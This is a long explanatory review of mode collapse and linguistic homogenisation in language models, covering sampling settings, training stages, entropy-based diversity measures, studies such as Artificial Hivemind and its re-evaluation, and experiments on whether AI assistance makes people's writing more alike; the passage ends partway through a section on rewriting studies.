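# Mode collapse and linguistic homogenisation in language models, and whether personalization can counter them

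## What mode collapse, homogenisation and personalization mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in response to prompts. A model often gives nearly the same few answers to a prompt that has many good ones. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the most frequent value in a set. Linguistic homogenisation is the related concern that the writing of different people, or of different models, becomes more alike in wording, structure or style. Personalization means adapting a model's output to one person. Because people differ, this could make output more varied, but whether it helps depends on which kind of variety is missing. A model may give one person the same answer each time they repeat a request, or give the same answer to many people who each ask once, and fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other.

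### One request, asked many times

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models the request "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. When they plotted the replies by similarity of meaning, they saw two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had a language model label what each reply compared time to. Of the 750 replies, 80.5% used a river. The weaver came fourth, at 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and rarer images included glaciers, candles and a calligrapher. So *Artificial Hivemind* was wrong about the two clusters but right that the replies are concentrated. Of 2,150 replies that Jiang's group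 had collected from 43 models, 90.2% used a river. Time is a favourable example, though, because it drew some of the least varied replies of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

"The same answer" can mean several things here. Someone who regenerates a response will probably get another river in different words, and so will someone who switches to another company's model. Occasionally the wording is identical. Jiang and colleagues found that two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a self-help page, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

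If a model has no information about the user, 50 samples for one person and one sample for each of 50 strangers all come from the same distribution. Someone who regenerates a response many times can see the repetition, but strangers who each see one decent metaphor have no reason to complain. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that training has the same problem, because a collapsed model's outputs can each score well, so a measure that grades them one at a time cannot detect the collapse.

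### A model as a probability distribution

At each step in generating text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the fragment "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model computes a raw score of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises *e* to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

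The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. A model and a prompt therefore define a distribution over all possible replies, and mode collapse is a property of that distribution. Mode collapse can occur even when no single sentence is likely. For example, the river metaphor may be spread over thousands of sentences that are each improbable but together account for four fifths of the total probability.

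How the program picks a token matters as well. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest one, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and two settings adjust the draw:

- Temperature divides the raw scores before the softmax. At 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. In the textbook's example a temperature of 0.5 lifts "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 lifts it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 leaves the four words nearly even, between 0.23 and 0.27.
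- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to *p* and discards the rest. With *p* = 0.9 the example keeps "all", "the" and "your" (0.92 together) and drops "that".

Cutting off the tail is useful because rare tokens, though each is improbable, would together be sampled often. A lecture in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* shows untruncated sampling continuing "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Jiang's group sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, so the rivers appeared even with random sampling.

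Users of many current models cannot change these settings. A table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a March 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, although GPT-5.2 accepts them when its reasoning is off. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for calling many providers' models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. Where the settings are available, they only reshape the distribution that training produced and add no information about the user.

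### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At each step, its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 40% of writers in some context wrote about a river, an ideal model would do so 40% of the time. The result of pretraining is a base model, which *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) treats as a mixture of many human speakers.

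A base model continues text and makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training covers everything after pretraining and has three main parts.

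Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers to instructions, still using the next-token penalty. This teaches it the question-and-answer format.

Preference optimisation trains a model using judgements about which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict those judgements. The language model then generates replies, and training makes the ones that score highly more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Lambert stresses that SFT adjusts the model token by token, whereas preference training uses judgements of whole replies and also shows the model what to avoid.

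Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement with a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

Pretraining and SFT train a model to match how often each continuation appears in its training data. Training on rewards or preference judgements teaches it which replies are better, without specifying how often each good reply should appear.

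### Three terms that are easily confused

Mode collapse usually means that a post-trained model favours a narrow set of responses over the broader range of plausible ones, which is how *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) defines it. This definition doesn't specify how much variety a model should have. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) instead compares the model's outputs with a target distribution. A model is collapsed if its outputs are, on average, more alike than the target's, and over-dispersed if they are less alike. Both problems appeared in the paper's experiments, depending on the model and dataset.

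The choice of target matters even for the river metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a pool of replies full of rivers could be a defect or a faithful copy of human habit. Only human replies to the same prompt could show which. The researchers ran a small pilot to collect such replies, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use the results.

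Linguistic homogenisation is a loss of variety across a body of texts. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence of it in style, perspective and ways of reasoning. Homogenisation often accompanies mode collapse, but either can occur without the other. A model that offers ten different plots in the same even prose has not collapsed in its ideas, but it may still make its users' styles more alike. If a thousand writers each used a model stuck on a different answer, every model would be collapsed, but the writers as a group would remain varied.

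Model collapse is the deterioration that occurs when developers train successive models on text that earlier models wrote. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, describe its characteristic sign as the loss of the tails of the original distribution, meaning rare content. Mode collapse is different because it can occur in a single model after one course of training. The literature does not consistently distinguish the two terms. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found at least four phenomena called "model collapse", including collapse to one or a few modes, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a count of eight definitions of model collapse, one of which is sometimes called "mode collapse".

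### When the same answer is the right answer

Users who ask for the capital of France don't want the answer to vary. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight types according to what a user would count as a meaningful difference between two replies.

| Type of request | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
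| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The option drawn |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, while the result stays fixed |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
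| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, genre, tone and other creative elements |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view taken |

The types also matter when choosing a remedy. A method that increases variety everywhere could lead a model to misstate history when answering an encyclopedia question, as Jain and colleagues warn. Sameness is also wanted in shared conventions, such as how a team of programmers formats dates.

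The last row is a difficult case because whether sameness does harm can depend on whether one looks at each user or at the whole population. A single sensible gift suggestion may serve each person who asks perfectly well. But if millions ask and all receive it, there is still a loss, though no individual user experiences it.

### Three routes to personalization

A model can produce different output for different people only if it receives information about them, which can happen in three ways.

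The first is context, meaning the text the model is given when it answers. This includes a user's self-description, answers to a questionnaire, or a persona prompt, which is an instruction to answer as a described person, real or invented. Context doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The wording of a request is also context and varies from person to person, but this variation may have little effect on the replies. Jiang and colleagues found that replies to paraphrases of the same request still shared whole phrases.

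The second route is memory, in which the system stores material from earlier conversations and draws on it later, usually by placing some of it back into the context, so the user does not have to supply it again. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared memory with context. Its 992 participants sought advice from a model daily for five days. Some models drew on the conversation history, some on a survey taken beforehand, and some on neither.

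The third route changes the weights, typically by training an adapter. This is a small set of added weights that a provider can store separately for each user while leaving the main model unchanged.

None of these personalization methods guarantees varied output. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), which learns a compact representation of each user, cautions that a personalized model should not collapse to one narrow pattern when its user may have several plausible preferences or styles.

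### Variety within users and between users

A standard identity from information theory separates the two kinds of variety exactly. Fix one request. Let U be a user drawn at random from the population and Y the answer that this user receives. The entropy of Y, written H(Y), measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

It is zero if everyone always gets the same answer, and 2 bits if four answers are equally common. The identity is

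H(Y) = H(Y|U) + I(Y;U)

H(Y|U) is the average within-user entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is for a given user, averaged over users. I(Y;U) is the mutual information between user and output, or how much knowing the user helps predict the answer. It measures between-user diversity and is zero when every user has the same distribution of answers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four users each ask a question with four possible answers. Suppose first that they all share a model that gives the answers probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The most likely answer contributes 0.85 × log₂(1/0.85), about 0.20 bits, to the entropy, and the other three contribute 0.05 × log₂ 20 each, about 0.65 bits together. Total entropy is about 0.85 bits, and none of it comes from differences between users.

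If each user instead has a different favourite, still with probability 0.85, each answer has probability (0.85 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05)/4 = 0.25 across the population. Total entropy therefore rises to 2 bits, the maximum for four answers. Each user's own distribution is as lopsided as before and still has 0.85 bits of entropy. The remaining 1.15 bits come from differences between users. The table adds three further arrangements.

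| Arrangement | Total (bits) | Within users | Between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same favourite, at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Two pairs of users, each pair with its own favourite, at 0.85 | 1.47 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Each user has a different favourite, at 0.85 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Each user always gets a different fixed answer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Everyone gets all four answers equally often | 2 | 2 | 0 |

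The last three rows have the same total entropy, but users would experience them quite differently. With fixed personal answers, outputs vary as much as possible across the population, but each user always gets the same answer. When everyone gets the same four answers with equal probability, each user sees full variety, but nothing is personalized. A study that reports a single figure for everyone's pooled outputs cannot distinguish these cases. Under the identity, personalization lowers total entropy if it reduces the variety each user sees by more than it increases the differences between users.

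The between-user term also cannot exceed the information the system has about its users. One yes-or-no fact can contribute at most 1 bit, which is enough to split the four users into pairs but not to tell all four apart. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) reaches the corresponding result for a model whose best reply is fully determined by its input. If the model receives little information about each user, its output cannot vary much across them. Asking more questions allows more variety if the replies are sensitive enough to the answers.

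Mutual information measures how much the output depends on the user, not whether it suits them. A system that permanently assigned each of the four users a favourite at random would score the same 1.15 bits as one that had learned their tastes. The entropy also depends on deciding beforehand which replies count as the same answer. Two river metaphors in different words are two answers if replies are compared as exact strings but one if they are compared by image, and comparing by image gives the same set of replies a much lower entropy.

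## Measuring the variety of model output

Measuring variety involves five steps, one of which is deciding which replies count as the same answer. Studies that reach different conclusions about the extent of mode collapse often differ in how they handle one of these steps.

1. Choose requests that have many good answers. Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 real questions that people had put to GPT-4 and had a newer model, GPT-4o, sort them. This yielded 26,070 open-ended requests, a collection they named Infinity-Chat. More than half ask for creative content.
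2. Decide what ought to vary, such as the plot of a story or the method of a proof.
3. Sample repeatedly, in a fresh conversation each time and with fixed settings. One reply per model can show how models differ from each other, but not how much any one of them varies.
4. Group the replies into kinds, or compare them in pairs.
5. Set the result against a baseline. The best is usually a set of human replies to the same request, which is also the hardest to get.

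### Comparing the wording

The least compute-intensive measures count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word runs in a set of replies divided by the total number of two-word runs, so a higher value means more variety. Self-BLEU scores how many n-grams each pair of replies has in common, so a lower value means more variety, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* explains. Jaccard similarity ignores word order and divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either.

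These measures are easy to reproduce, but they can score two sentences with the same idea as more varied than two with different ideas. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" contain six two-word sequences, four of them distinct, so their Distinct-2 is 0.67. "Time is a river" and "the hours flow like water" express the same idea, but they score the maximum of 1 because they have no two-word sequence in common.

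### Counting kinds of answer

The alternative is to sort the replies by whatever matters for the task and count the groups. People, a trained classifier, or a language model given instructions can do the sorting. For one-word answers, a program can match the words.

Suppose ten replies to one request fall into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1. There are four kinds of answer, but a user would mostly see one. Entropy reflects how common each kind is. The common answer contributes 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7), about 0.36 bits, and each rare one contributes 0.1 × log₂ 10, about 0.33 bits, for a total of about 1.36 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives an effective number of about 2.6, meaning the replies are as varied as if there were about 2.6 equally common kinds. Effective numbers are easier to compare than bits, because doubling the number of equally common kinds doubles the effective number but adds only one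 bit of entropy.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, use the probability that two items drawn at random from the pool are the same. If kind *i* appears *cᵢ* times among *N* replies, this is

Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

In the example only the group of seven can produce a match, so the probability is 42/90, or about 0.47.

Ten replies may be too few, however. Three of the four kinds appeared only once, which suggests that more are still to be found. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, and Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, borrow their solution. It estimates coverage, the share of the total probability that belongs to kinds already seen:

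V = 1 − (f₁/n) × [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

Here *n* is the number of items sampled, *f₁* the number of kinds seen once and *f₂* the number seen twice. The example has *n* = 10, *f₁* = 3 and *f₂* = 0, so coverage is 0.7, and the next reply has roughly a 30% chance of being a new kind. Equal sample sizes underestimate the variety of the more varied of two models, because more of its rare answers remain unseen. Wright and colleagues therefore discard items at random from the better-covered samples until coverage is equal.

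### Comparing the meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Mean pairwise similarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of replies. Ten replies, for example, form 45 pairs.

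*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed a way to turn similarities into an effective number. The method arranges the similarities between *n* replies in an *n* × *n* matrix and divides it by *n*. The eigenvalues of the result describe how the pool spreads over independent directions, and they add up to 1, like probabilities. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy, calculated with natural logarithms. It ranges from 1, when all the replies are identical, to *n*, when no two are at all similar (*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, 2026). If replies in the example had similarity 1 when they were of the same kind and 0 when they were not, the eigenvalues would be 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the Vendi score would again be 2.6. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds variants that give more weight to rare items or to duplicates.

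Real embeddings of two replies to the same request are similar even when the ideas differ, because the replies share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between model replies that answered the same request with different ideas. The table shows how this affects the measures, assuming a similarity of 1 within a kind and 0.7 between kinds.

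| Ten replies, grouped | Kinds | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Mean similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5, 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.36 | 2.6 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| All different | 10 | 3.32 | 10 | 0.70 | 3.2 |

Ten entirely different replies still have a mean similarity of 0.70. Mean similarity is also nearly the same for the pool with two kinds of reply and the pool with four, and it ranks them in the opposite order from entropy.

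### Agreement with human judgement

Jain and colleagues tested several measures on 105 pairs of GPT-4o replies. Eleven people judged whether the two replies in each pair differed in a way a user would care about. The rank correlation with the majority view was 0.63 for vocabulary and 0.78 for embeddings. Language models did best, at 0.90 to 0.94, when the researchers told them what should vary in each type of task.

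The instructed judges' advantage was largest for questions with one correct answer, where the correlation for embeddings fell to 0.43. They were not clearly better in creative writing, where they scored between 0.67 and 0.87 and embeddings scored 0.79. People also agreed with each other least often on the creative writing pairs. None of these comparisons is precise, because there were only 15 pairs per type of task.

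Schaeffer and colleagues also object to language models as judges because the models tend to favour text resembling their own. They argue that no measure of sameness in meaning has yet been validated on the kind of requests and at the scale that current claims about homogeneity involve.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues ran the largest embedding-based study. They selected 100 Infinity-Chat requests that people had confirmed were open-ended and collected 50 replies to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026).

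For each model and request, the researchers averaged the similarity between pairs of the 50 replies. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas random pairs of replies from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They then tried min-p sampling, which raises the cut-off for unlikely tokens when the model is more confident, at a temperature of 2. Extreme repetition fell, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

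Replies from different models were almost as close. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 was about as close to OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to one of Alibaba's Qwen models (0.82). For each request, the team also pooled the 1,250 replies from all 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight models on average. Switching assistants may therefore do little to help someone find a fresh idea.

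The study also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each reply or comparing each pair. People often disagreed about which of two replies was better. Automatic scorers, including reward models, matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or rated the replies about equally good. Using such a scorer to remove poor replies before measuring variety may therefore remove good ones too.

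### What the re-evaluation changed

Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the basic measurement, finding an average within-model similarity of 0.805 across 15 models on requests for metaphors. But they objected to the baseline, which compares replies to different requests. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air will have low similarity whoever writes them, so almost any two on-topic replies to the same request will look alike by comparison.

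They proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of replies that answer the same request but express different ideas. They identified these pairs by clustering the embeddings for 50 requests and by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15. Of the different-idea pairs, 32% exceeded 0.8 by the first method and 20% by the second. A pair above the threshold could therefore easily contain one reply that uses a river metaphor and another that uses a thief metaphor. But the 61.2% that Jiang's group reported is two to three times as high, so a real effect remains.

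That remaining effect is harder to interpret. It shows that models repeat themselves, but not that they do so more than people. Any pool in which some replies repeat an idea will show more similarity than a baseline made only of different ideas, and a pool of human replies would contain repeats too. The stricter baseline may also be too strict, because it consists of model replies, and their shared style could make different ideas look more similar than they would in human writing.

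The finding about eight models has a similar problem. The 50 most similar replies would all come from one model if every model had its own distinct style, and from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable. Eight is between these, and nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 varied writers.

The mistaken claim that metaphors about time form two clusters came from a plot that reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, which captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in Schaeffer's reproduction. Counting clusters in the full embeddings is also unreliable. On the replies that Jiang's group had collected, three methods found 4, 5 and more than 40 clusters. Labels for what each reply compares time to, the source of the river's 80.5% share, are easier to interpret, but the effective number still depends on what one counts. Of the 750 replies, 132 listed several metaphors to choose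 from. The effective number was 6.2 with every comparison included, but 1.9 among the 617 replies that gave a single metaphor.

In their October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues describe two visually prominent regions in the plot, acknowledge that random pairs are not a matched baseline, and present changes to training as one part of the remedy. Schaeffer's group disputed the original paper's call for solutions at the training level, partly because rewording the prompt also raised measured variety.

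### Comparisons with people

Neither study compares models with people, but others do. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) draws its human baseline from a Reddit forum where many users write stories for the same prompt. It keeps duplicate and near-duplicate stories because people also repeat popular ideas, and removing the repeats would overstate human diversity. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people and models completed the same metaphor tasks, and the most varied set of model replies was 75.3% as diverse as the human pool.

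In the widest comparison, *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and ran each request eight times per model. Because a program can match single words exactly, the results do not depend on embeddings or judges. Oak made up 95% of all answers for trees, and a single answer made up at least 80% in 28 of the 96 categories. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The one-word limit doesn't explain this uniformity, since oak led just as clearly without it.

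For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with published surveys in which people listed examples of a category, counting only each person's first answer. The top answer averaged 69% among the models and 36% among people, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Oak was the first answer of 31% of people. Because this comparison uses repeated answers from each model but one from each person, Parikh also counted only each model's most frequent answer in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The people surveyed were American undergraduates around 2004, and they were listing many examples rather than naming one, so the match is imperfect. But a gap this large is hard to attribute to the procedure, and it is the best evidence so far that models give a narrower range of answers than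 people and do not merely copy a narrow human habit.

When asked to name a country, 66% of the Americans named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. When models avoid the most common answer, they tend to agree on the alternative. For example, mustard made up 91% of their condiment answers other than ketchup.

Parikh scores each model by surprisal, the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is roughly the share of the other models' answers that match. An answer that matches half of the others scores 1 bit, and one that matches a sixteenth scores 4. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most conventional model, at 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 was the least, at 5.30. A model can score high while giving the same answer every time, because the score only compares it with other models. Claude Fable 5, for example, differed from other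 models by naming gouda as a cheese, but it did so in all eight runs.

### Poems and the long tail

One-word answers reveal little about longer writing. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. All the models used "light" in more than 40% of their poems. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". The word "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, but in no more than 2% of poems by any other model.

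Yet every model also had many rhymes and words that it rarely used. Each produced between about 9,800 and 20,100 different rhyming pairs, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. The most frequent 1% of those pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of the rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. For words, the top 1% accounted for 46% to 62% in the models' poems and 25% in the human ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the size of the collections, since each model wrote about 70,000 poems and the human collection has 1,442. A larger collection contains more different words, so its top 1% includes more of them.

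The tail matters when choosing a remedy because the model already produces rare words and rhymes, so a method can draw them out without having to teach them. But a reader who asks for one poem will almost certainly not see a rhyme that appears once in 70,000.

### Facts, and changes over time

Wright and colleagues measured variety in factual claims. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims that implied each other. They computed the effective number of distinct claims per topic. GPT-5 had the highest average of any model, at 2,621, while the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110. The web pages had lower coverage than the models' output, so the true gap is probably larger.

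Letting models search for sources raised their scores. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, but the scores do not depend on whether claims are true, so a model could score higher by making more varied mistakes.

Within most model families, newer releases made more varied claims than older ones. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found that responses from different companies' models became more similar over time, which looks like the opposite trend. They studied 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, comparing models from different companies released at about the same time. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between models (1 minus cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 Infinity-Chat requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The decline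 held in all 1,000 resamplings of which model represented each company.

The two results are compatible, since a model can cover more facts than its predecessor while its answers move closer to a competitor's. Patel's group took one reply per request from each model, so their data cannot show whether individual models became more repetitive. They also had no human baseline and did not control for length. On the uses test, they embedded each model's whole list as a single text. A drift towards a common format could explain some of the decline.

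Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over successive releases, while some Claude 5 models became less so. But after separating small models from large ones, Parikh found no significant trend across the six main families. The evidence for convergence is therefore fairly strong for the unusual-uses test but weak for open-ended requests in general.

### Errors that often mislead

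Differences in length and formatting can look like differences in ideas when free-form answers are compared by embedding. Parikh made this comparison in a pilot for the census, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 appeared to be the most unusual model because of its wordiness and layout. When limited to one word, it was more conventional than most models and never gave an answer that no other model gave.

A small change in the wording of a request can change the result substantially. Diamond made up 30% of the answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when Parikh asked for "a precious stone", the wording used in the human survey. Comparisons between models and people, or between two studies, therefore need identical wording, and general claims need evidence from many requests.

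Settings may not do what the researcher intends. Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, which should remove nearly all random variation, but the spread of answers did not change for 47 of the 105 models. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, average surprisal rose from 1.54 bits with the default settings to 2.10 without reasoning. A difference between two models may therefore come from how their providers run them.

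Mistakes also count as variety unless someone checks the answers. Parikh examined 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 gave. Fifteen were valid, and most of the other seven did not fit the category. For example, Phi-4 gave "barometer" as a type of weather.

Finally, a measure that tracks only known clichés can show an improvement when a model has just replaced them with new ones. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave models a list of overused character names to avoid, such as Elara and Elias. The models used the listed names less often but began to overuse others, many of which no real person appears to have. Counting the listed names would not reveal this new repetition, but measuring the probability that two characters share a name would.

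## Measuring whether people's writing grows more alike

A model's repetitive output does not necessarily make its users' writing more alike, because people may ignore its suggestions, edit them, or use it only to check facts. Researchers studying linguistic homogenisation therefore have to compare texts by many people, using one of three main designs.

| Design | What researchers compare | What it can establish | Main weakness |
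|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Texts by people who write with or without a model, as chance decides | Whether access to the model causes a difference | Short tasks, and models that soon become outdated |
| Rewriting | The same human texts before and after a model revises them | What the model's edits do | No writer is there to reject or correct the edits |
| Before and after | Texts from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | Whether real-world writing changed | Other things changed in the same years |

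### Randomised experiments

Padmakumar and He (2023) ran an early experiment with 38 writers for *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* The writers produced argumentative essays of about 300 words in three settings: alone, with GPT-3 (a base model), and with InstructGPT (a model trained on human feedback). Writers using a model could press Tab to see five possible continuations. The experiment yielded 100 essays per setting, ten on each of ten topics.

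The researchers had a model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then used the lists to calculate each essay's average similarity to the other nine on its topic. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many words two texts share in the same order. It averaged 0.154 for essays written without a model, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays differed significantly from the others. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, and each model supplied about a third of the text, so heavier use of InstructGPT does not explain the difference. The text that writers typed themselves did not become more alike.

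The effect is small and less certain than the significance test implies. The test treated the essays as independent, but the same people wrote several of them, and each essay's score depends on the other nine.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested the effect of giving writers AI-generated ideas instead of sentences. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story and gave a random two thirds access to either one or up to five story ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Access to up to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness, which included how publishable the story was, by 9.0%.

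The stories also became more alike. On a 100-point scale, a story's similarity to the average of its group rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with five. The scores of unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases were about 11% and 9% of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma because each writer gains from using the ideas, but the stories as a whole become less varied.

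Later experiments mostly had similar results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, April 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled effect as *d* = 0.334, meaning that AI-assisted work was more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores are normally distributed, a random AI-assisted piece would be more similar to its peers than a random unassisted piece is to its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

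The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of suggesting improvements to public transport, as opposed to listing uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect persists after people stop using AI, but few studies have tested this.

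An experiment loses the benefit of randomisation if researchers regroup the participants afterwards. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 access to GPT-4o mini. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. But the heavy users were the 27 people who chose to let the model write much of their essay. People with no firm opinion may be more likely to do that, so the model may not have caused all of the difference. Comparing all 55 people with the other 45 would avoid this problem. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone.

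### A shift in the average and a fall in variance

AI can change everyone's writing without making it more alike. Suppose five writers' texts have complexity scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how spread out the scores are.

| What the model does | Scores afterwards | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Adds 3 to every score | 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 9 | 8 |
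| Moves every score halfway to 9 | 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5 | 7.5 | 2 |

Only the last row shows homogenisation. A study that reports only the mean would find a larger change in the middle row, where the writers differ from each other as much as before.

The variance also depends on what share of writers use the model. Suppose that a random half of the writers in a large population with the same spread of scores use the model that adds 3. The variance rises from 8 to 8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3² = 10.25, because the population now contains two groups with different averages. It returns to 8 once everyone uses the model. A body of published text could therefore become more varied while a new tool spreads and less varied later, even if the tool's effect on each text never changes.

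### Rewriting existing texts

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) is the largest study of homogenisation, covering more than 880,000 texts. It combines rewriting with a comparison over time. For the rewriting part, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro revised 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, following neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text".

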